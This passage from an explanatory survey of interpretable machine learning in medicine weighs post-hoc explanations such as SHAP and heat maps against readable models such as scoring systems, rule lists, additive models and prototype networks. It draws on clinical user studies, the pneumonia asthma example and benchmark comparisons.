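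Completeness can make an important input appear irrelevant. Suppose a model predicts risk from a patient's temperature alone. Completeness requires temperature's contribution to equal this patient's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk. If both are 30%, the contribution is zero, even if another half a degree would sharply raise the predicted risk.

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a general result by imagining a user who must choose between two descriptions of the model near a given case, such as "the output rises with this input" and "the output falls". The user's sensitivity and specificity are the chances of recognising each behaviour when it is present, in the worst case. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, they prove that anyone who relies only on complete and linear attributions is subject to the limit

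specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit. This limit exists because, for any behaviour near the case and any contribution, some model of this kind has both.

A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out that attributions usually work, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. In a simple family of one-input models, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a chosen at random, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on standard datasets and tested how well attributions showed whether an input raised or lowered the output, and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was near chance. However, the image test used single pixels, and a doctor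 would more naturally ask about a region.

The theorem assumes continuous inputs, so the example with findings A and B shows the same weakness but is not strictly a case of the theorem. In both cases, anyone who wants to know what the model would do in another situation can change the input and run the model again. With two findings, four runs cover every combination. Bilodeau and colleagues found that this direct approach can outperform elaborate attribution methods if the user first decides exactly what she wants to know. Attributions are also dependable when the model is linear, but a doctor could read a linear model without them.

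### The case for explaining afterwards

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations do not reproduce a model's reasoning, but argue that these explanations can still help doctors. A consultant explaining a diagnosis also reconstructs her reasoning, and her colleagues rely on her account even though it often differs from the mental process that led her there. Scientists likewise learn from idealised models they know to be false. Hatherley and colleagues would judge an explanation by whether it helps a doctor anticipate how the tool behaves, decide well and justify the decision. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its inputs. Bilodeau's theorem is compatible with this, since it shows only that attributions are unreliable for some flexible models.

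They also think the black box problem is too varied for any single solution. A doctor can combine an explanation with what she knows about the tool's designers, training data and error rate. Explanations can cause over-reliance, but so can confident colleagues. Designers can reduce this danger by making the doctor record her own judgement first or wait 30 seconds for the tool's advice.

Hatherley and colleagues concede in a note that the comparison with human experts has a limit. They describe a manager who rejects an upgrade, citing a genuine lack of money, but whose real reason is fear for their own role. The lack of money is a good justification, but the manager would still refuse if the money arrived. Similarly, an unfaithful explanation of a model's answer may give a sound medical reason for it and still mislead the doctor about what would change the answer.

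The best evidence for explanations added afterwards comes from an experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Each radiologist assessed the same 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lung lesions. A neural network scored each X-ray from 0 to 100, and the radiologists knew that a score below 90 meant a suspected lesion. The network was wrong on five X-rays. Of the radiologists, 61 were randomly assigned to see only the score and 52 to see a Grad-CAM heat map as well.

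In Senoner and colleagues' study, radiologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on X-rays with and without lesions) was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the map, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from X-rays without lesions. Radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of these without the map and 77% with it. Those with the map took no longer to decide.

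Hatherley and colleagues quote a sentence from the paper's discussion saying that experts with heat maps were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. The radiologists' results support only the first part. With the map, they followed 82.1% of correct predictions, up from 72.4%, but overruled 50.8% of wrong predictions, down from 57.7%. Over the 50 X-rays, the average radiologist with a map followed about four more correct predictions and overruled about 0.3 fewer wrong ones. The gain outweighs the loss, and the loss could be due to chance because only five predictions were wrong. Still, these results provide no evidence that the map helped radiologists notice the network's mistakes.

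The sentence fits the other experiment in the paper, in which 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected images of 200 circuit boards. Workers with heat maps overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions and had a balanced accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 86.4% and 88.6% for workers without them. According to the supplement to Senoner and colleagues' preprint, the factory software scored a board by its similarity to images of faultless boards, and the map coloured each pixel by its distance from those images. The workers therefore saw something close to the calculation, whereas the radiologists saw a reconstruction of what a 121-layer network had done. The two tasks differ in too many other ways to prove that the more faithful map explains the better result, but the result is what an advocate of built-in transparency would expect.

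A heat map can also be useful without being faithful. It directs the radiologist to a spot on the X-ray, where she can check for a lesion herself. A map that consistently points to suspicious places is good enough for this. The maps in the experiment were fairly consistent in this sense. On the eight X-rays that the network flagged, they had an average correlation of 0.92 with the maps from one alternative method and 0.63 with those from another. No radiologists in the experiment worked without AI or with a transparent model, so it shows only that a map is better than a score alone.

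Making a tool more persuasive may help experts who reject too much good advice. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports a trial from *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in head scans. The AI was right in 80% of cases. Rejecting correct advice lowered participants' performance more than accepting wrong advice did. With correct advice and annotations on the scan, their odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. This figure does not separate the effect of the annotations from that of the advice.

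### What clinicians like and how they decide

Other studies ask clinicians which explanations they prefer. Brown and colleagues showed 39 nurses and physicians five invented patients whom the network rated as high risk. For each patient, the clinicians saw an attribution made with Integrated Gradients, a counterfactual, and a rule listing conditions that were enough to keep the prediction much the same whatever the other measurements were. They rated each explanation from −2 to +2.

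| Effect the clinicians reported | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the predictions more | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Understood the model better | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Attributions also had the most influence on which measurements the clinicians considered important. Eighteen of the 39 wanted several types of explanation together, and most preferred short versions. Brown and colleagues recommend that designers put attributions first.

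The study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. An expert had confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk, so the clinicians had no false alarms to detect and their greater trust went untested. They felt they understood the model best with Integrated Gradients, one of the methods that Bilodeau's theorem applies to. Because a list of contributions is easy to read, readers can wrongly believe they know how the model would behave.

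Bergomi and colleagues came closer to measuring decisions. They asked ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, to review ten real COVID-19 patients each and say whether they agreed with a prediction that the patient should go to hospital or stay at home. For every patient, the clinicians saw a SHAP chart, an AraucanaXAI tree and a Bayesian network, a transparent model that diagrams the probabilistic dependencies between inputs. The clinicians rated SHAP highest and the Bayesian network lowest. In two recorded sessions, they spent on average 17 seconds on the SHAP chart and between 20 and 30 on the network, which they often skipped.

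The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the predictions were wrong for half of the patients. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. This cannot be attributed to SHAP specifically, because they saw all three explanations before they answered. They may also have accepted wrong predictions because these always came last, after five correct ones, and many concerned borderline patients. Still, the clinicians' approval of the explanations clearly did not protect them from error. The Bayesian network's poor ratings should also concern advocates of built-in transparency, because a faithful display does not help clinicians who skip it.

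Explanations also vary in their effect on decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that explanations and displays of uncertainty were prominent features in 53 studies and had both good and bad effects.

### Choosing for a particular tool

The evidence favours trying a readable model first. The team can train one on the same data as its best opaque model and compare the two on new cases. The comparison should focus on the errors that matter in the decision, such as missed melanomas, and the team should check that the intended users can read the readable model. If it performs about as well, the opaque model has no advantage to offset the uncertainty of its explanations. If the opaque model is clearly better, the argument that patients deserve the best available results is a serious one, and the choice depends on what users need the explanation for.

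A user who can check the tool's suggestion directly needs less from the explanation. The radiologist with a heat map can inspect the area it marks, so the team mainly has to show that the map improves her readings. An alert that a patient will deteriorate within 24 hours gives the nurse or doctor no lesion to inspect. If they must decide from the explanation whether a particular alert is mistaken, the explanation has to match what the model computed. Neither clinicians' ratings nor the radiologists' results show that ordinary post-hoc explanations are good enough for that, so there is a strong case for building transparency into such a tool, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate.

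Sometimes the team cannot change the model, because a supplier owns it or a regulator has already approved it. Da Silva points out that models built around prototypes require a new architecture and retraining, while post-hoc methods work on the existing model. When the model is fixed, the team can favour explanations produced by running it on altered cases. For the patient with findings A and B, the screen could show the predicted risk with each finding removed, so that the doctor could tell which of the two models she was using. If the team prefers a heat map, it can repeat the randomisation and pixel-removal tests on its own network, including on cases that the network gets wrong. It can then label the map as a guide to where to look, the use that the radiologists' results support.

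## Building readable models for records and measurements

A readable model is easiest to try when the data are already in a table, with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. Experts know what "age" and "heart rate" mean, so the model doesn't need a detector for them, as it would for a veil in a photograph. Designers usually choose between scoring systems, rules and additive models.

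### Scoring systems

A scoring system gives each finding a small whole number of points. The user adds up the points for the findings that are present and looks up the total in a table. Suppose that a score for predicting a complication gives 2 points for confusion, 1 for fast breathing and 1 for low blood pressure, and that the log odds of the complication equal the score minus 3. Log odds of s correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), which gives these risks:

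| Score | Log odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% |
| 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | +1 | 73% |

A patient with all three findings scores 4 and has a risk of 73%. The same patient without confusion would score 2 and have a risk of 27%. The doctor can use the card to work out the risk with one finding removed, which she could not do from the SHAP contributions for findings A and B. She needs the column of risks to do this, because points don't all add the same amount of risk. The first point adds 7 percentage points and the third adds 23.

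A simple way to choose the points is to fit a logistic regression, a model whose log odds are a weighted sum of the findings, and round the weights. Rounding can lose useful information. Weights of 1.6, 1.4 and 0.6 would round to the 2, 1 and 1 in the example, so the score gives the same 12% risk to a patient with only fast breathing and a patient with only low blood pressure. With the unrounded weights, their risks are 17% and 8%. Other methods search directly for the whole numbers that fit the data best, with a penalty for each finding used to keep the score short. The search gets slower as the number of candidate findings grows.

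Scores also need cut-offs. If patients over 65 get a point, a patient's estimated risk jumps when she passes that age and doesn't change as she gets older. More cut-offs make the jumps smaller but the card longer. A score stops being readable when a busy user can no longer add it up, or when its items overlap. A designer might add a point for "confused and over 80" to a card that already has a line for confusion, because the combination is dangerous. Confusion then affects two lines, and neither alone shows how much it matters.

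### Rule lists and small trees

Rules handle combinations of factors more naturally. A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first one that fits the patient determines the answer: "If she is confused, the risk is high. Otherwise, if she is over 80 and breathing fast, the risk is high. Otherwise, it is low." A decision tree tests similar conditions but can branch further whether or not a condition is met.

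The standard way to grow a tree is greedy. The software tries every question, keeps the one that best separates the outcomes, and repeats this within each resulting group. It never reconsiders an earlier question, so it can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose a high dose of a drug harms light patients and a low dose harms heavy ones. Weight and dose may each fail to separate the outcomes alone, so the software may start with a less relevant question.

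Newer methods look for the best tree as a whole. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested one called GOSDT, which works on yes-or-no inputs. It calculates limits on how good families of trees could be and discards those that cannot beat the best tree found so far, so it can prove that its final tree is optimal for the chosen balance between errors and size. Its trees are smaller than greedy ones and similarly accurate, but Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to keep models small take considerably longer to train.

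The user reads the rule or path that applied to the patient. Izza and colleagues found unnecessary conditions in trees. Rule lists have another problem. Each rule depends on all those above it, so the doctor has more to remember when the rule that applies is further down the list. If the fifth rule is "otherwise, if she is under 40, the risk is high", it applies only to patients whom the first four rules did not cover. A doctor who reads it alone could conclude that young patients are generally at high risk.

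### Additive models

An additive model replaces points with curves, so it needs no cut-offs. For a risk, its formula is

log odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one input and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of inputs. The user finds the patient's age along the bottom of a plot and reads its contribution to the log odds up the side. A heat map shows each pair. Unlike a saliency map, this heat map is part of the calculation.

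Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted such a model to the records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia, of whom about 11% died. The software built a curve for each of the 46 inputs from many shallow decision trees that used only that input, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It repeated the process on 100 random resamples of the data to show how much each curve varied. It then searched the remaining errors for useful pairs of inputs and kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. It then shifted every curve so that its average over the training patients was zero, so a value above zero means a higher risk than average for that input.

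Age contributes about −0.25 to the log odds of death for patients under 50 and about 0.35 for those over 85. A patient over 85 therefore has nearly twice the odds of dying of an otherwise identical patient under 50. The curves also capture detail that is lost when measurements are divided into ranges. Medical experts had earlier defined such ranges, including ten age bands, and when Caruana and colleagues trained the additive model on them, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

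The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which revealed a fault in the data. The records contained no heart rates in that range. Staff had apparently treated these rates as normal, and the database stored them as zero. If a nurse typed a rate of 80 into a tool built on this model, the tool would rely on a part of the curve that was not based on any patient's recorded heart rate.

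### The asthma rule

The pneumonia records came from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients were safe to treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Researchers also tested a less accurate program that learned rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

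The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. Caruana (2017) points out in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The inputs described the patients but not the intensive care they received, so the benefit of the treatment appeared in the models as an effect of asthma.

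A tool that used this rule to decide on admissions could have killed people. It would have sent patients with asthma home because their predicted risk was low, depriving them of the treatment that made it low. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same data. They knew ways to correct this pattern, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks in favor of logistic regression because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women had also received more intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective.

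Caruana and colleagues' additive model also learned the asthma pattern, which was visible in its plots. The plots also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patterns have the same cause as the asthma pattern. However, they picked out these curves themselves and did not test whether clinicians would notice them.

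An expert can repair such a model by setting the asthma curve to zero. Because every curve averages zero, this does not bias the predictions overall. But the model then gives asthma no effect on risk, when untreated patients with asthma are at higher risk. The expert can instead redraw the curve so that asthma raises the risk, but she cannot estimate from the data by how much, since few of these patients went without intensive care. The usual accuracy test also cannot confirm that the repair worked. The test patients received the same treatment as the training patients, so a safer model may score slightly worse.

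Deleting the asthma column and retraining is less reliable than editing the curve, because correlated inputs such as wheezing can take over part of asthma's effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that curves can change in this way whenever someone adds or removes a correlated input and retrains.

Whether a curve needs repair depends on the decision the model supports. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unedited model is correct for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under normal care, but a doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs a different model. He also advises being suspicious of jumps at round numbers, which almost always come from human behaviour or policy. His other repairs include making the age curve keep rising beyond 100, where the original dipped based on very few patients.

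Even a sensible curve shows only a correlation, so a doctor should not read it as the effect of a treatment. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) explains why changing one input while holding the others fixed can give a wrong answer. If a drug lowers a patient's temperature, her heart rate may fall too, and moving along the temperature curve alone leaves out that change. Zapata Gonzalez proposes drawing a diagram of which variables cause which, fitting a readable model for each variable from its direct causes, and passing any change through the whole chain. The answers depend on the diagram being correct, which no one can fully verify in practice.

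Finding a bad curve also requires someone to look at it. The pneumonia model has 56 curves and heat maps, which a team of doctors could inspect in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it has 4,456. For a single patient, the software can sort the contributions by size, and usually fewer than 100 matter. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, and the six largest contributions were all drugs, mostly for cancer or the side effects of its treatment. Sorting the contributions helps a doctor understand the prediction, but it doesn't show whether one of the thousands of other curves contains a mistake like the asthma rule.

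### Does readability cost accuracy?

In the pneumonia study, the additive model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. For readmission, the additive model and boosted trees tied at 0.783. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and nobody can read the combined model. Results like these support Rudin's claim about accuracy in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*.

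A readable model can often predict about as well as a more complex one because, when many models perform about equally well, there is a better chance that one of them is simple. Researchers call this multiplicity of models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For example, if two blood tests of kidney function, urea and creatinine, rise and fall together in almost every patient, models that rely on urea, creatinine or both will make nearly the same predictions. Chance also makes small differences in accuracy hard to detect. With 1,000 test patients, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the test may not separate models whose true accuracies differ by less.

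The same effect makes any single readable model less trustworthy as a description of the world. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), Chang, Tan and colleagues compared algorithms for fitting additive models and found that equally accurate models could produce different or even contradictory curves. Models that used only a few inputs could miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare groups of patients. They judged tree-based versions, like Caruana's, the most trustworthy. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) treats this variety as a chance to choose the model that best suits a particular user. A team could do this, but should first fit several models and show the experts where the curves disagree. Otherwise an expert might approve a curve only because it confirms what she already believed.

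In recent benchmarks, the best opaque models outperform readable ones on average. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets, using Elo ratings, a chess system that turns wins and losses into expected win rates. The explainable boosting machine, a modern version of Caruana's additive model, had a rating of 1,292. LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, had 1,532, so it should be the more accurate of the two on about 80% of datasets.

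The average gap between the additive model and LightGBM appears to be small. The best model on each dataset had on average 14.4% less error than the additive model and 8.3% less than LightGBM, which suggests that the additive model's error was roughly 7% higher than LightGBM's. If LightGBM had an AUC of 0.85 on some medical task, a gap of that size would put the additive model at about 0.84. The difference most likely arises because boosted trees can combine many inputs at once, while the additive model combines at most two.

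Since then, tabular foundation models have overtaken boosted trees. Developers train these neural networks in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. Given a hospital's past records and a new case, the networks predict the outcome without further training. In the October 2026 TabArena results in *TabAbax* (2026), the foundation model TabFM has a rating of 1,781 and the boosted-tree model LightGBM has 1,411, so TabFM should win on about 89% of datasets. On a broader set of 142 datasets, the expected win rate falls to about 67%. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical accuracy advantage of foundation models over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points. An additive model that trails boosted trees would trail these models by more.

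Little can be inferred from these averages about a particular hospital's data. Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, reanalysed TabArena one dataset at a time and found nine datasets on which no newer model improved on the older ones. The additive model was never the only one to reach the best performance on a dataset, but it could tie for best, which is enough for a team that also values readability. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared additive models with opaque ones on tabular data, and Billa and colleagues regard the results as strong evidence against a general trade-off.

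Billa and colleagues compared readable models only with one another, on 216 datasets. The explainable boosting machine was the most accurate at predicting quantities. It had a slight lead for yes-or-no outcomes, which include most of the medical risks discussed here, but the other methods overlapped too much to rank clearly, apart from one that did badly. A dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best. A team predicting a yes-or-no outcome therefore has little reason to rule out a small tree or a logistic regression before trying it.

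Benchmarks like TabArena are also limited because they test models on cases drawn from the same source as the training data. A model that has learned the asthma rule scores higher for it in such a test. Part of an opaque model's lead on medical data could come from patterns that an expert would remove if she could see them. Nobody has measured how large that part is, so a team cannot assume that the lead is worthless. When the team compares an opaque model with a readable one on its own data, it should let the experts edit the readable one first.

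Foundation models may also help narrow the gap between opaque and readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a 2024 foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. The user can still read the curves, although the network that produces them is opaque.

### Visible rules that people cannot read

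A team can choose a readable form, accept any loss of accuracy and still produce a display that nobody understands. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* (Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues, 2026) discusses a tool that predicts whether radiotherapy for breast cancer will leave a patient with a swollen arm. Its 207 rules came from a group of 30 neural networks, designed so that software could convert their decision boundaries into cut-offs. The rules average only 3.5 conditions each, but a patient can match several rules at once, and the conditions refer to 79 columns with names such as "IMRT_UNKNOWN", which means the record does not show whether she had a certain kind of radiotherapy.

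Clinicians and AI researchers on the project grouped the 79 columns into 29 clinical factors, such as smoking, diabetes and tumour size. The software then gave each factor a weight based on the rules the patient matched. A factor got more weight if it appeared in more of those rules, if it made up more of a rule's conditions, and if that rule covered many patients. Umbrico and colleagues showed 29 people, some of them AI experts, three displays for each of four invented patients and asked for ratings from 1 to 5.

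| Display | Interpretability | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rules | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Radar chart of factors | 3.45 | 3.33 |
| Ranked list of factors | 3.85 | 3.82 |

Both grouped displays scored significantly higher than the raw rules. The AI experts' ratings did not differ significantly from the others', so technical training did not seem to make the rules much easier to read. The participants only gave their opinions, though, and did not answer questions about the patients or make a decision. The grouping, the weights and the layout also changed together, so the ratings cannot show which helped.

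The weights made the summary less faithful. Umbrico and colleagues took the ten columns that each method ranked highest, replaced their values with those of other patients and measured how far the model's support for its answer fell. The average fall was 0.26 with the new weights, 0.30 with a plain count of how often each column appeared in the matched rules, 0.38 with SHAP and 0.04 with columns in random order. A summary taken directly from a model's rules can therefore be a worse guide than a post-hoc method to what would change the answer. However, SHAP was less consistent. When the software compared the patient with a different sample of 30 others, fewer than half of SHAP's top ten columns stayed the same.

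A factor's weight also omits the cut-off. A doctor can see from the weight that body mass index featured heavily in the matched rules, but not whether those rules applied above 25 or above 35, so she cannot judge whether the threshold makes sense for her patient. A designer could keep the clinical groups, rank them by the plain counts, and let the doctor open any group to see its rules.

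## Building models for images and signals that show their evidence

A pixel has no fixed meaning, unlike a column in a table of patients. A curve showing how the brightness of one pixel affects the risk of melanoma would be useless, because that pixel falls on a different part of the mole in every photograph. The same is true of a single voltage in a recording of brain waves. Designers who want a transparent tool for such data usually let a neural network process the raw input, and they make only the last steps readable.

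A prototype network compares a new case with stored examples and adds up the similarities. A local-evidence network scores small patches of an image separately and averages the scores.

### Comparing a case with stored examples

In 2019 Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, on which many later prototype networks build. Its neural network converts a photograph into a coarse grid and describes each cell with a list of numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length. The software measures the distance d between the prototype and each cell, and converts it into a similarity. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, give the formula as

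s = log [(d + 1) / (d + ε)],

where ε is a very small number. The similarity is high when d is near zero and approaches zero as d grows. The highest similarity anywhere in the grid becomes the prototype's score. The last layer multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the results for each possible answer.

During training, the software moves each class's prototypes towards images of that class and away from images of other classes. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image, so the user can view the prototype as part of an image.

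Suppose a tool for reading brain waves has three prototypes, and the log odds of a seizure equal the sum of the recording's weighted similarities to them.

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a typical seizure | 0.9 | +2 | +1.8 |
| B: the start of a seizure | 0.6 | +1 | +0.6 |
| C: a patient chewing | 0.8 | −2 | −1.6 |
| Total | | | +0.8 |

Log odds of 0.8 correspond to a probability of 69%. A doctor can compare the new recording with prototype A herself. If she thinks they look nothing alike, she can subtract the match's 1.8 points, which leaves log odds of −1.0, or a probability of 27%. She can see from the table exactly how much her disagreement changes the result, but not why the network gave the match a similarity of 0.9.

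### Scoring one patch at a time

Most image networks combine information from across the whole picture, so it is hard to tell how much any one region contributed. BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019, avoids this by computing each score from a small patch. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025), Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues adapted it to photographs of the retina. Each image is 512 by 512 pixels and is divided into about 3,600 overlapping patches, which measure 33 by 33 pixels and start 8 pixels apart. The network gives each patch a score for disease, and the average score determines the probability that the image shows disease.

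If an image had only four patches, with scores of 6, 0, 0 and −2, the average would be 1. If that average is the log odds of disease, the probability of disease is 73%. Setting the first score to zero would lower the average to −0.5 and the probability to 38%. A heat map of these scores therefore shows the values used to calculate the probability.

A map with thousands of faint scores would still be hard to read, so Djoumessi and colleagues add a penalty during training for the total size of the scores, positive or negative. The network then learns to keep most of them close to zero. A stronger penalty gives a cleaner map but can make the model less accurate.

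Because a patch's score cannot depend on anything outside the patch, the model cannot take into account how two distant findings relate to each other. The design suits early eye disease, whose signs are tiny and scattered, but Djoumessi and colleagues warn that the maps may explain less in advanced disease, when lesions can cover large parts of the retina. Rudin's complaint that saliency maps show where but not how also applies to some extent. The user sees which patch scored highly and has to work out what in it mattered, although such a small patch usually contains few possibilities.

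### Reading brain waves in intensive care

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Intensive-care units use it to detect seizures, and each additional hour of seizures raises the risk of permanent disability or death. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents ProtoPMed-EEG, a prototype network that sorts 50-second recordings into seizures, four rhythmic or periodic patterns that can also be harmful, and everything else.

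The data were 50,697 recordings from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, about half for training and half for testing. The recordings were labelled by 124 raters from 18 centres. Pairs of raters agreed only 52% of the time on average, so the "correct" label was the one that most raters chose. A recording could become a prototype only if it had at least 20 votes. The full interface shows these votes, so a doctor can see whether the raters agreed about the matching prototype or were divided.

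Much of the disagreement comes from patterns that lie between two classes. Earlier prototype networks assigned each prototype to one class, but ProtoPMed-EEG also has prototypes for intermediate patterns, such as those between a seizure and periodic discharges on one side of the brain. These discharges are more dangerous when they come faster, and the fast ones tend to match the intermediate prototypes. Barnett and colleagues suggest that such a match could help doctors decide how aggressively to treat a patient, which the class name alone would not do.

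The interface also shows the similarity, weight and contribution of the three most important prototypes. On a sample screen, a prototype with a similarity of 0.911 contributed 0.392, while one with a similarity of 0.760 contributed 0.417 because its weight was larger. A doctor who looked only at similarity would have misidentified the most influential prototype.

Making ProtoPMed-EEG readable did not reduce its accuracy. It had an AUC of 0.87 for seizures, compared with 0.86 for the opaque network that supplied its starting weights, and it did at least as well on the other classes. On 1,500 recordings from a second hospital, its average AUC was 0.85, down from 0.91.

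Barnett and colleagues invited 13 people to try the tool, and eight completed the study. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several fields, but no EEG specialists. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the tool and once without. Five started without it and three with it.

Average accuracy was 47% without the tool and 71% with it, and all eight participants improved. They recognised 45% of seizures unaided and 65% with help. They also took longer, averaging 32 seconds per recording instead of 25, although times varied widely. Practice cannot explain the whole gain, because the three who used the tool first did worse without it two weeks later, even though they had already seen the recordings.

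The gain still cannot be credited to transparency. Participants using the tool saw one matching prototype next to a bar chart of the model's predictions, and no group saw the bar chart alone. Non-specialists who copied a fairly accurate model would also have improved. Experts also largely agreed on the recordings used, so the study provides little evidence about the ambiguous patterns for which Barnett and colleagues designed the intermediate prototypes.

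### Screening for early eye disease

Djoumessi and colleagues included a condition with the prediction alone. Their tool looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that causes no symptoms in most early cases and is hard even for experienced ophthalmologists to spot. They trained it on 34,350 photographs and compared it with a ResNet-50, a standard opaque network, trained the same way.

The readable model correctly classified 90.6% of 6,956 new photographs from the same source, and the opaque one 91.4%. On ten collections from other countries and cameras, each model was more accurate on five. Djoumessi and colleagues call the two comparable, which is fair for overall accuracy. However, in the first test the readable model detected 70.9% of the diseased eyes and the opaque one 76.5%, so the readable model missed about 100 more of the 1,838 cases. Its AUC was also lower, at 0.904 against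 0.935. A screening service would need to decide whether it could accept the extra missed cases, or whether a lower threshold for referral would prevent them without too many false alarms.

Three ophthalmologists then marked the lesions on 65 of the photographs. The software drew boxes around the highest-scoring patches, up to 12 per photograph, and 96% of the boxes contained a marked lesion. The share was 97% for moderate disease but 78% for mild disease, where help is most useful. In a direct comparison, the readable model scored 94%, while Guided Backpropagation, a post-hoc saliency method applied to the ResNet-50, scored 66%. The gap was much wider on photographs from elsewhere, where Guided Backpropagation never exceeded 34%.

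These percentages measure agreement with doctors, not faithfulness. The readable model is faithful by design because its boxes mark scores that enter the average. The two sets of boxes also came from different networks, so part of the gap may reflect what the networks had learned rather than how the software explained them.

Six ophthalmologists with 4 to 17 years of experience then read photographs in three conditions. Each condition had 60 photographs, split equally between healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. Djoumessi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them.

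| What the ophthalmologists saw | Accuracy | Accuracy on mild disease | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 61.1% | 48.3% | 15.2 s |
| Photograph and prediction | 75.8% | 61.7% | 15.9 s |
| Photograph, prediction and evidence boxes | 78.6% | 73.3% | 11.7 s |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction, which brought the ophthalmologists to about the model's level. Adding the boxes produced roughly ten more correct answers out of 360, which could be due to chance. The improvement on mild disease looks larger, but it was also not statistically significant compared with the prediction alone. The boxes had a clearer effect on speed, saving about four seconds per photograph, which makes sense because a reader who knows where to look does not need to search the whole retina for a dot.

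The study's design weakens even this result. Djoumessi and colleagues number the conditions 1 to 3, in the order of the table, and do not report randomising them. If everyone did them in that order, the ophthalmologists had the most practice by the time the boxes appeared. Practice alone would probably have made them faster in the second condition too, which did not happen, but the study cannot rule out a practice effect. Three of the six ophthalmologists had also co-written the paper and marked the lesions for the earlier test, so they knew what the boxes were supposed to achieve.

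The improvement in accuracy came from photographs that the model had classified correctly. When the model was wrong, neither its prediction nor the boxes made a detectable difference, though with only 15 such photographs in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Doctors may not be able to spot the model's errors by checking the boxes. When two clinicians examined 30 healthy photographs that the model had confidently called diseased, they found that the boxed patches typically contained real abnormalities, but too few or too mild for a diagnosis.

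The study supports showing ophthalmologists where to look, as the heat-map experiment did for radiologists. But no one in the study saw boxes from a post-hoc method, so it cannot show that ophthalmologists benefit from the boxes being part of the calculation.

### When the network's match looks wrong to a person

The three-prototype table is useful only if the patches the network scores as similar also look similar to the doctor. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that nothing in a prototype network guarantees this. The network can assign nearly identical lists of numbers to patches that look unrelated to a person, or very different lists to patches that look identical.

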